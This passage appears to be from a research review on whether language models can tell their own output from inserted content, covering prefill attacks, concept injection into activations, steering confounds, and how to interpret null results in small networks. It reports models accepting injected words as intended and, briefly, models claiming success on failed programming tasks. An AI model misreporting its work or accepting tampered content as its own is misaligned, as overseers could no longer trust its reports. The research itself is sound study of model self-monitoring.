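| Reasoning before the answer | 34% | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 9% | 0% | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance depended on different cues. To test style, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the prefills while keeping the position and the arguments. For Opus 4.5, this multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 but had little effect on resistance. To test preference, they compared prefills that argued against the model's preferred option with ones that argued for it. Arguing against it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Style also had the larger effect on detection in the two other Claude models, but not in Gemini 3 Flash, where rewording made no difference and the direction of the argument multiplied the odds of detection by 3.7. Four of the eight models hardly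 ever flagged a prefill.

When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it often explained why it was suspicious. For inserted reasoning, it mentioned an odd structure in 97% of these explanations, mainly a visible thinking tag that it rarely produces for casual questions. For the other two kinds of prefill, the most common reason it gave was a style unlike its own. In half of its explanations about earlier replies, it also cited a contradiction, such as a first answer that differed from the last. These are the model's stated reasons, as sorted by another model, and may not be what caused its verdict. The experiments with reworded prefills are better evidence of the cause.

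The imitation test gives the strongest indication that the model was judging whether a text resembled its usual writing. The model saw five of its natural replies before it wrote the prefills, so that they would sound more like what it normally writes. Detection by Opus 4.5 then almost disappeared, as the table shows. These prefills still argued for an option that the model had rejected seven times out of seven. If it had been comparing the text with what it was about to say, it should have detected many of them from the mismatch.

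Resistance is also weak evidence of source monitoring because a model can treat a prefill as its own and still reject it. On questions about ethics and AI safety, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while balanced accuracy at detection (the average of the accuracy on tampered and untampered text) fell from 67% to 53%. The model's responses rarely attributed the text to someone else. Instead, they attributed the error to the question or described the inserted answer as the model's own mistake.

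The detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning rose to 96% when models had time to reason, and fell when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. The low rates in the table therefore partly reflect caution, or the demand for an immediate answer. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, almost none mentioned the replacement, although some could identify such turns well above chance when asked.

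Longer transcripts provided other misleading cues. Opus 4.5 denied producing 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly, but there was no comparison with transcripts of its own bad behaviour, so it may just have been rejecting the behaviour. On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. Opus 4.6 denied producing almost everything, including most of its own successes. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign of tampering, and its answers changed once the researchers removed them.

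### An inserted word and an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic looked for the trace itself by intervening on the internal activity of Claude models.

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly on a wall, and asks what word it thinks about when it reads it.
2. The experimenter fills in the reply with a random word, for example "bread".
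3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter runs the same conversation again, but this time adds the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's internal state while it processes the sentence, before the inserted word.
5. The user asks the same question. The model now often accepts the word as intended, and may invent a reason why it came to mind.

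Lindsey obtained the pattern for a word by recording the model's activity just before it replied to a request to talk about that word, then subtracting its average activity for 100 other words. Adding such a pattern to a model's activity is called concept injection, and other experiments use it to test whether the model can name what was added.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, varying the strength and layer of the injection, and measured how often the model disowned the inserted word. Injecting the pattern for that word slightly past the middle of the network lowered this rate. Lindsey also injected patterns for other words, to check that the change did not come from disturbing the model in general. Injecting the matching pattern after the inserted word, during the question about intention, had no similar effect. The models could still copy out the sentence, so the injection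 had not simply erased what they had read.

The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other models. The comparison uses each model's largest reduction across all strengths and layers, which tends to overstate the effect in every model because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Lindsey also used only one wording of the question.

### A stored intention or a better fit

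Lindsey's interpretation is that the model computes some prediction of what the assistant will say before the reply begins, and that this prediction remains available in its stored activity. When the user asks about "bread", the model compares the word with that prediction. The injection adds "bread" to the prediction, so the word now matches.

A less interesting explanation is that the injection alters the model's representation of the sentence, so that the sentence seems related to bread. When the user asks about the word, the model would then infer that it meant "bread" because the word fits the altered representation, without consulting any earlier intention.

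Lindsey's controls don't decide between these explanations. An unrelated pattern makes "bread" neither more expected nor more fitting. Adding the right pattern after the word might fail because it comes too late to change an intention, or because it doesn't change the sentence that the word has to fit. Copying the sentence correctly shows that its wording survived, but what it seems to be about could still have changed. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from working everything out again from the raw text to reading a finished intention, with many intermediate representations that the model could use.

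The results count against a check that relies only on the wording of the text, since the wording was the same in both runs. They also fit the odds given earlier. If the injection raises the probability of "bread" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, the odds go from 200 to 1 in favor of insertion to 10 to 1 in favor of the model having produced the word. Even a comparator that worked properly would then accept "bread", and it would be wrong, because the word is still an insertion. The experimenter has only changed what the model would probably have said.

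A more decisive experiment would separately alter activity in the sentence and at the point just before the reply, where the prediction of the next word is most directly available. The experimenter could add the pattern to the sentence and then restore the original activity at that point. If the model still accepts the word, apparent fit is enough for acceptance. Adding the pattern only at that point would instead change the prediction without changing the representation of the sentence.

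*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a related test in which a chat-trained model answered a question and then had to report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The researchers used pairs of prompts, one vague and one about a specific topic. In one condition, the model answered the vague prompt itself and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced its stored activity for the vague prompt with activity from the specific one, it falsely reported a prefill. In the other condition, they prefilled an answer on the specific topic, and the model correctly reported the prefill. Replacing the stored activity in the same way suppressed these reports.

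This improves on Lindsey's design because the replacement activity comes from a real prompt rather than an artificial pattern, and because it can lead a model to deny producing its own text as well as to accept someone else's. The paper interprets the activity at the user's words as a stored intent, which the model compares with the answer just before it gives its verdict. But this activity also represents what the user asked, so replacing it in every layer in effect gives the model a different question, which the original answer will no longer fit. The result supports a stored intent only to the extent that it persists when the early layers, which stay closest to the wording, keep their original activity.

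Other work supports the assumption that a model can read its earlier states. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model from another family, could detect that someone had injected a concept into its earlier context. The paper did not test whether the model used its earlier state to decide who had written something.

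Wang and colleagues have only behavioural evidence for newer Claude models. In their test with replaced turns in ordinary conversations, Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. A model could do this by noticing style, by comparing the turn with a stored prediction, or both, and the score doesn't show which.

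## Concepts inserted into a model's activations

A model that judges a text can always use clues in the text, such as its style. Concept injection can remove those clues, because the experimenter adds a concept that nothing in the input refers to and then tests whether the model detects anything.

### How an experimenter adds a concept

Let *h* be the vector of a model's activity at one layer and one position in its input. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built the direction for "dog" much as Lindsey built the pattern for "bread", starting from the request "Tell me about dog". They subtracted *h̄*, the average vector for the same request with 50 unrelated words, and scaled the difference to a length of 1:

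*v̂* = (*h*(dog) − *h̄*) / ‖*h*(dog) − *h̄*‖

During the test, they replaced *h* at chosen positions with

*h* + *α*‖*h*‖*v̂*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the original vector and *α* is the injection strength. With *α* = 0.2, the added vector is 20% as long as the original.

Lindsey's experiments instead add a fixed multiple of the unscaled difference, which makes layers hard to compare. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the unscaled difference had an average length of 289 at layer 21 and 5,784 at layer 41, while the length of the activity grew only from about 16,000 to 51,000. A multiple of one would therefore disturb the activity by about 2% at layer 21 and 11% at layer 41. Scaling the difference fixes the size of the disturbance, but disturbances of the same size can still have different effects.

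With this method, the experimenter knows the concept's source and has a record of which concept was inserted, where and how strongly. No role tag or wording reveals this to the model, and the method also avoids the ambiguity of a copied word. However, that source is the experimenter's intervention, not ordinary input or the model itself.

### About one concept in five

For Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activity and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from an odd word in its own output. In one response,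 the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. Random vectors had to be much stronger before Opus 4.1 detected any, and it then reported only 9 out of 100.

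Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to reality monitoring. The model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept at the same positions. It could usually repeat the sentence when asked to, and name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about. All the models did well above chance, but each question told them which kind of content to give, so they never had to decide whether the injected concept had been in the sentence. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising, since the two answers could draw on different layers.

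### Steering and the tendency to answer "yes"

Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, an effect called steering. A model that says "yes" and then has to name a concept may therefore name the right one without having recognised it. The "yes" might also be a side effect, if injections make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often.

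A much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, failed the same check in *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). Its accuracy at detecting injections appeared to reach 97%, but the injections raised its preference for "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

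The same model did well on a task where a preference for "yes" doesn't help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, but it succeeded only when the injection was in the first few layers. An injection that early may have much the same effect as changing the words, so the model could have been picking out the odd sentence.

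*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large models can detect an injection without identifying the concept. The researchers tested two models, including a 235-billion-parameter Qwen, with 821 concepts. At any one layer, Qwen reported at most 54% of injections and correctly named at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 75% were "apple". When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it still detected about as many injections, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often than before. Much of the naming therefore seems to come from the injection steering the model during its answer.

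They also found a tendency to say "yes" that Lindsey's unrelated questions would miss. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, on 29% of trials it reported feeling that it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, Qwen still reported an injection in itself more often than it said "yes" to any of these control questions, so some detection remained after the controls.

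### A circuit that reports disturbances

The best reply to the "yes" objection comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examined the internals of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. If injections worked only by pushing activity along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its exact opposite could not both make the model report an injection. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. In 23% of pairs, both injections led to a report. The researchers traced detection to components in later layers that promote "no" by default. Other components respond to many different disturbances and suppress this default.

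The researchers also looked at when the ability appears in training. Gemma's base version reported an injected concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. This training compares ordinary replies and does not teach the model about injections, so the monitoring ability developed without supervision for it. False reports almost disappeared at the same stage, so part of what the model learned may have been to reliably answer "no" when nothing had been injected.

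A model can detect a disturbance without identifying its source. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but the researchers did not alter its activations. Two models that had passed the usual test often called these trials injections. That mistake was reasonable when their only other option was to report nothing unusual. But the models still could not tell these trials from real injections when the researchers added a third option, that the text had been manipulated.

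Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They are mainly interested in whether a model represents its own states as states, and they point out that a model could identify a source without doing so, for example by reporting an injection whenever activity was unusually large. Source monitoring can be that simple, but it requires telling the sources apart, which these models did not do.

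### Six models that report what they see

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to identify both a concept and its source. On each trial, the model received an image that was plain grey or showed an object, and the experimenters could inject a concept independently of the image. The prompt explained that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then filled in three fields: the main object it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what that thought was. The injection began only when the model started its answer, after it had read the image and the question.

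A trial counted as a correct identification if the model reported a thought, named the right concept and did not also list it as seen. Gemma met this criterion on 34.7% of 150 trials with a grey image. It reported a thought in only three of 972 trials without an injection, and never after a random vector of the same relative strength. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the rate on the other 100 was nearly as high, at 33%. Injections never made Gemma answer "yes" to any of 100 unrelated questions.

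The 34.7% comes from a lenient measure that accepts some associations, such as "loyalty" for "dog". With exact matching, which the table uses for naming, it was 31.3%. To measure steering alone, the researchers made the same injection but asked Gemma for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma then named the concept only 3.3% of the time.

| Model | Reported a thought after a concept injection | Reported a thought after a random vector | Identified the concept | Named it under steering alone | Listed it as seen |
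|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B (50 concepts) | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | No usable result | 48.7% |

Among the models with a usable steering control, only Gemma identified more concepts than steering alone produced. LLaVA did not follow the format of the steering prompt. Qwen3-VL reported most injections but rarely named the concept, much like the larger Qwen in Lederman and Mahowald's study. The injected concept fairly often affected what the smallest Qwen wrote, but the model hardly ever reported it.

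Gemma's lead over its steering control is large, but it depends on how the control is worded. Lederman and Mahowald found that the Qwen model they tested gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, but 2% when asked for the first word that came to mind. A strong default answer can crowd out an injected concept, and defaults vary with the question. A second control, perhaps asking Gemma for a word unrelated to the image, would help show how much of the difference comes from asking about thoughts.

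### Thoughts reported as sights

Gemma often identified the injected concept but misattributed its source. When shown a grey image, it listed the concept as seen in 0% of trials at an injection strength of 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. This fits the idea that a system judges a signal's source partly by its strength, as Dijkstra and colleagues suggest people do.

The wording of the prompt mattered just as much as strength, so strength can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image, correct identification fell from 34.7% to 10%, and Gemma listed the concept as seen on 65% of trials. When they asked about the injection before asking what the model saw, correct identification fell to zero.

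Some of these errors could simply be steering. The "seen" field came first, and a grey image contains no object to name there, so an injected "dog" might fill the first space for a noun. If so, a visible object should help by filling that space. LLaVA's correct identification did rise, from 6.7% to 16%, when the image showed an unrelated object. Gemma's instead fell to 2.7%, and the share of injections it reported fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Real photographs had much the same effect. When the researchers injected the concept four layers earlier, Gemma still reported 45% of injections with an object in view, and it correctly named both the object and the injected concept on 9% of trials.

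With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of images of objects, although nothing had been injected. The "thoughts" were associations, such as "temptation" for an apple or "loyalty" for a dog. The reports of injection were false, but the model must have supplied the associations itself, because they were neither shown in the images nor injected. If the question had been whether the word came from the image or from the model, "thought" would have been the right answer.

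The researchers also injected concepts at the positions that hold the image, using directions built from the model's activity while it processed pictures of each concept. At layer 21, Gemma listed these concepts as seen on almost half of the trials and reported an injected thought on at most 2%. Strong random vectors at the same positions led it to report a thought up to 46% of the time. Gemma could therefore respond to a disturbance there, but it generally treated content that resembled a real image as part of the image. This failure is less damning than it sounds, because if an injection reproduced exactly the activity that a real dog would cause, no later layer could tell the difference.

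### Faulty reports and content treated as visual

When Gemma does not report a thought, it may have the concept available but answer "no", or it may treat the concept as part of the image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by changing the model's activity again at a later layer.

The researchers first recorded Gemma's activity just before it answered "yes" or "no" about whether a concept had been injected, using only trials with an injection. They took the difference in activity between the trials that leaned most towards "yes" and those that leaned most towards "no" as a reporting direction. They then added this direction to Gemma's activity on trials with concepts they had not used to build it.

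- Under the prompt that asked about the injection first, Gemma had reported nothing. With the added direction, it reported a thought on 80% of trials and correctly identified the concept on 38.7%. There was one false alarm on 12 images without an injection.
- Under a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, "yes" answers rose to 39%, but correct identification reached only 2.7%. Gemma still listed the concept as seen on 49% of trials.

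They interpret the first result as a blocked report and the second as a concept assigned to the wrong source. The contrast is informative, but the recovery under the first prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the added direction has produced a "yes", the model has to name something while the concept injection is still active, so the injection might supply the right name by steering the output.

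In the second intervention, the researchers examined the effect of a visible object by overwriting the activity at the image positions with activity from a grey image, starting at different layers. When the overwriting started by layer 15, correct identification returned to about 33%. When it started at layer 25 or later, correct identification stayed below 3%, and Gemma listed the injected concept as seen on 69% to 77% of trials. The critical information therefore reaches the rest of the model between layers 15 and 25, well before the injection at layer 37. By layer 25, the model may have encoded that an object is in view, and the injection may then determine which object it reports.

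### Injected objects in captions

The same injections affect ordinary descriptions. The researchers took 108 photographs, chose an object that was absent from each, and asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption, using a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the absent object. When they injected the object's visual direction at the image positions, 87% of captions mentioned it. Injecting the concept while the model wrote its answer had less effect, with 5% of captions mentioning the object at a strength of 0.2 and 42% at 0.4.

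When Gemma was asked directly whether the object was in the image, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated concept or a random vector raised them about as much. Gemma could apparently still check the image for a named object, but did not apply such a check to its own caption. The captions show that inserted content can end up in a description of the image, but Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether vision-language models invent objects for the same reason when nobody has interfered with them.

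### Artificial disturbances and ordinary content

These experiments are relevant here only if noticing an injected concept is related to keeping track of content that a network produces normally. There is a reasonable case that it is. To report an injection, a model has to compare its activity with what would be expected from the context, and no label marks the concept as injected. Lindsey points out that the models never encountered injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. If that purpose is to check whether content fits what came before, the same mechanism might also help a model distinguish its own guesses from what it has read.

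The argument against treating the detection of injected concepts as source monitoring is that the network does not produce those concepts itself. An injected concept stands out because nothing in the context leads to it, whereas a network's own guess follows from its earlier input. The small agent's memory of the display and its own estimate are both normal products of its processing, so a detector of disturbances would respond to neither and provide no information about *S*. Lindsey also lists the artificial setting as a limitation, since it may misrepresent what models do under natural conditions.

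The objection seems stronger. Singh and colleagues' models could not distinguish an injection from a strange prompt, and the difference between a guess and an observation is far smaller. The injected concept also had little effect on how Gemma judged its own answers. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues prefilled the wrong object as its answer, Gemma disowned the answer 99% of the time, apparently because it did not match the image. Injecting that object beforehand made Gemma accept the answer in at most 1.3% of trials, unlike the Claude models in Lindsey's prefill experiment.

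Two kinds of experiment could test whether a model's detection of injected disturbances is related to how it tracks the source of ordinary content. In the first, researchers could disable the components that Macar and colleagues found and see whether the model also gets worse at separating its own guesses from what it has read. The second would use no injections. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had Gemma write a fixed sentence about an image while imagining some other object, and its activity shifted towards the direction representing that object. The model generated this content itself, but the instruction named the object, so the model could have found the source by rereading the prompt. If the model instead had to imagine an animal of its own choice, the experimenter could try to read the choice from its activity and later ask the model whether that animal had been in the image.

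## What a null result in a small network shows

When a test finds no source tracking in a small network trained on a task, the network may not track sources, or it may track them in a way the test missed. If it does not track them, then either tracking sources would not have improved its answers on that task, or it would have and the network failed to learn it.

### Published null results

A null result would be most informative if a network trained only on a task loss failed to track sources even though tracking them would have helped. Nobody seems to have published such a result. Wu and Xiao's agents learned to react when the echo of a message differed from what they had intended to send, by becoming more likely to speak next. They developed no such reaction when the echo was silent or came from another episode, but those echoes contained no useful information about the agent's current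 message.

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) reports the closest null result in a small network. The study examined whether a recurrent network that predicts its input comes to register its own actions. The network had 192 hidden units and fewer than 100,000 parameters. It predicted a signal with four channels, each made of two sine waves plus noise. During bursts of activity, the network's action changed the first channel. Ye tested whether a linear probe could detect from the hidden state that the network had acted within the last 50 steps but was no longer acting.

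The probe detected only 12.3% of these moments. Making the action 1.5 times as strong raised this by 1.9 percentage points, and a nonlinear probe detected 1.4%. Ye concludes that the network can compensate for its actions when predicting without keeping a readable record of having acted.

The null result is weak evidence about what a task loss produces. Ye added a loss term that trained the network to classify each moment as acting, recently acting or quiet, which is explicit source supervision. In the experiments that trained on prediction alone, the recurrent weights were random and fixed, so the task loss could not shape the memory. Most of the results also come from one seed.

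Other features of the design also made a null result likely. The action stopped affecting the signal as soon as the burst ended, so knowing about it afterwards could have helped prediction only slightly. Training apparently didn't carry error signals back through earlier time steps, which would make it hard for the network to learn to store something for later. The nonlinear probe's low score doesn't prove that the information was missing, because Ye reports that the probe collapsed into giving the most common answer.

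*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (Han, 2026) rebuilt Ye's method of detecting self-caused changes in a small agent and ran 40 seeds. Without a signal about its own action, the agent's detection score fell from 0.83 to chance, 0.50. Han also compared agents with and without a slow learning channel that let self-caused events change later behaviour. Both detected their own effects equally well, but after Han cleared their episodic memory, only the agents with the channel still avoided a harmful action. A test of only this later behaviour would have given a null result for the other agents, although they could still detect what they had caused. The difference in behaviour is unsurprising, because Han had switched off the channel through which self-caused events could affect later behaviour.

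### What task accuracy reveals

An experimenter who knows the best possible accuracy with and without the source can learn a lot from a null result before trying another probe. In the worked example with an observation and a guess, the best possible accuracy was 90% with the source and 75% without it.

| Value of the source | The network's accuracy | What a null from the probe then suggests |
|---|---|---|
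| Zero | At the best possible level | The loss gave no reason to track the source |
| Positive | At the limit without the source | The network did not learn to use the source |
| Positive | Above the limit without the source | The network uses source information that the probe missed |
| Either | Below the limit without the source | The network has not fully learned the task, so the null says little about source |

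The third row follows from the definition of the limit. If no predictor without source information can exceed 75%, a network that reliably scores 84% must be using that information. It might encode the information in a form that a linear probe can't decode, as the small transformers without a naming head may have done with their rule. It might also have dropped its guess when the observation arrived, leaving no record of the source for the probe to find.

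This reasoning holds only if the calculated limit is correct. An accidental label, such as a difference in brightness, can also raise a network's score above 75%, so the experimenter has to remove it or include it in the calculation.

Small gains are easier to see on the trials where the claims disagree, because knowing the source helps only on those trials. An overall score of 78%, just 3 points above the limit of 75%, corresponds to 57% on disagreements. With 1,000 disagreements, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so 57% is clearly above the 50% expected without the source.

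Accuracy is the wrong measure when the source matters for something other than accuracy. The experimenter should compare log loss for a network that holds a single claim, and total penalties for an agent that can accept a penalty to look again.

### Ordinary causes of a false null

A weak probe is the most familiar cause of a null result. The probe may read the wrong layer or the wrong moment, have too few examples, or test for one direction when the network stores the source differently for each item. If one class is rare, a probe can also have high average accuracy without ever predicting that class. The experimenter should therefore report sensitivity in the signal detection sense, not just the share of one class that the probe detected.

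The training set-up can also remove the need to learn to track the source, either by supplying a label or by leaving out one of the sources. If the experimenter later removes the label, the network may have no other way of tracking the source. In both cases the null result is correct for that network, but it doesn't show what the network would have learned if trained without the label or with both sources.

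A less obvious problem is an objective that gives no partial reward. In the worked example, being somewhat better at identifying the source makes the network somewhat more accurate, so training can improve it gradually. But suppose a later signal indicates whether today's display was faulty, and a fault swaps the reliabilities of the observation and the guess. If faults occur half the time, both claims are right 75% of the time on average, and learning to use only the source or only the signal doesn't improve accuracy. If faults occur on only 20% of trials, the observation is right 84% of the time overall, so a network that learns only the source improves from 75% to 84%. An experimenter could therefore start with rare faults and make them more common later.

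In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task with a similar difficulty. Each output depended on whether the sum of certain input bits was odd or even, so knowing all but one of those bits was no better than knowing none. With 8 input bits, the models learned every version of the task. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 training steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32.

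A network that seems large enough overall can still lack capacity in one part. When Idei and colleagues reduced the number of units in their robot network's association or executive area, sensory attenuation did not develop properly. Baherwani and colleagues found that the transformers consistently did better with more attention heads, which select the earlier positions to read. On the task with sums of bits, many very small heads worked well.

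When a network is tested also matters. Baherwani and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that the same ability appeared at very different points in training for different seeds. An ability can also disappear. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, tested a model with 11.5 million parameters on eight structural abilities. Three peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in all five seeds, so a test of the final model alone would have missed them.

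### How many runs a null needs

If each training run has a probability *p* of producing source tracking, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit assumes that the test always recognises a network that tracks sources. If it recognises only half of them, the upper limit doubles.

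| Runs, all without a success | Upper limit with a perfect test | Upper limit if the test misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |

Five failed runs are compatible with source tracking emerging in almost half of all runs. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a success, even with a perfect test. These limits apply only to the architecture, task and training procedure used in the experiment. One convincing success would show that source tracking can emerge under those conditions.

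Such variation between seeds is common. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds for each size of Pythia. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten succeeded. An experimenter with a single small model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what models of that size can do.

### Showing that an effect is close to zero

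A result that does not differ significantly from zero may mean only that the experiment was too small. To argue that an effect is negligible, the experimenter decides how large an effect would matter, then uses an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude effects that large. A common version requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the chosen bounds.

Suppose any change in accuracy smaller than 3 points, a fifth of the possible gain in the worked example, counts as negligible. Ten networks exceed the limit without the source by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 6 points between networks. The 90% interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. It includes zero, but it also includes effects above 3 points, so it does not establish equivalence. With 40 networks and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.6 points, which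 establishes equivalence because every value in it is negligible.

Wu and Xiao's control with echoes from other episodes comes close to this procedure. They fixed a decision rule with a 20% threshold before they had the results. Forcing a mismatch changed the control agents' chance of speaking next by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, compared with 23 points in agents with a real echo. The confidence interval was extremely narrow, so imprecision does not explain the null result.

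The average gain can be near zero even if a few networks track sources very well. If one network in ten gained the full 15 points and the others gained nothing, the average would be 1.5 points, well within the bounds. The experimenter therefore has to report the result for every seed and use the limits on *p* as well as the equivalence test.

### Planting a source signal

A positive control checks whether the experiment could have detected source tracking if it were present. For the probe, the experimenter can add a known signal for *S* to the hidden state at several strengths and find the weakest one that the probe detects. A strong signal in a single direction is easy to find, so the added signals should include some that are faint and some that are spread across many units.

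Another control tests whether the network can use source information at all, by adding a clear source label to the input and training the same architecture on the same task. If accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, the network can use the label, so it probably failed to work out or remember the source in the original experiment. If accuracy stays at 75%, the problem is in the architecture or training procedure, and the original null result is weak evidence about source tracking. Ye did something similar by adding a running average of the size of recent actions to the input. The probe then recognised 56.5% of the moments after a burst, up from 12.3%.

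Baherwani and colleagues' attention experiment shows how precisely such a control can locate a failure. Their models had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the right three cells, learning began almost immediately. The models had failed because they weren't attending to the right cells, not because they couldn't do the calculation. The equivalent control for source would direct the network's attention to the moment when each item arrived, without indicating what that moment implies about the item's source.

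The experimenter can also give the network a complete solution by adding a loss term that trains it to represent the source. Once the network reaches 90% on the task, the experimenter removes that term and continues training on the task loss alone. If accuracy stays at 90%, the task loss can maintain source tracking, and the earlier networks had not learned it. If accuracy drifts back to 75%, the benefit of tracking was too small to outweigh other pressures in training.

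Ye used an extra loss to teach two networks to register whether they were currently acting. Accuracy was 95.3% for the network whose actions depended on its own state, and 91.9% for the one whose actions were noise with matching statistics. After Ye removed the extra loss and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps, accuracy was 94.9% for the first and 53.9% for the second. Ye infers that a network keeps a representation of whether it is acting only when that representation is useful for prediction.

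However, Ye had frozen the weights during those steps. A loss term affects a network only by changing its weights, so removing it cannot have caused the drop. The earlier 91.9% may have depended on weights that kept adjusting to recent events. A proper test would let the weights keep changing under the task loss.

### Whether small networks are too small

A null result in a small network may also be specific to its size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which appear in larger language models but not in smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these seemingly sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers measured performance.

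A ten-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right illustrates their argument. If errors are independent, a model that gets 80% of digits right gives a fully correct answer 11% of the time. This rises to 35% at 90% per digit, and to 90% at 99%. The model improves steadily, but its score for whole answers seems to jump suddenly. A source test with a pass mark could create the same illusion, for example if a network had to identify the sources of ten items without a mistake.

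The choice of metric does not explain every jump in performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced whole-answer accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

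The most common result switched from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The first successes appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were. So there was a minimum capacity, but a researcher who trained only one network per size would probably have overestimated it.

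Baherwani and colleagues support this account and add a possible cause. In Pythia, an ability appeared abruptly when the model learned the relevant attention patterns. Copying those patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the missing performance. Larger models learned such patterns earlier and more reliably. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both sides of the debate. Some jumps are real, but the model size at which they appear depends on chance as well as capacity. Baherwani and colleagues tested only fairly simple abilities in language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues studied larger models, but they retrained existing ones after resetting their last layers.

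A network's small size seems unlikely to prevent source monitoring in simple tasks. Remembering which of two claims was the observation takes one bit, and Wu and Xiao's agents, which had 128 hidden units, learned to compare intended and echoed messages. Size might matter more if the network has to infer the source from faint cues or keep track of many items at once.

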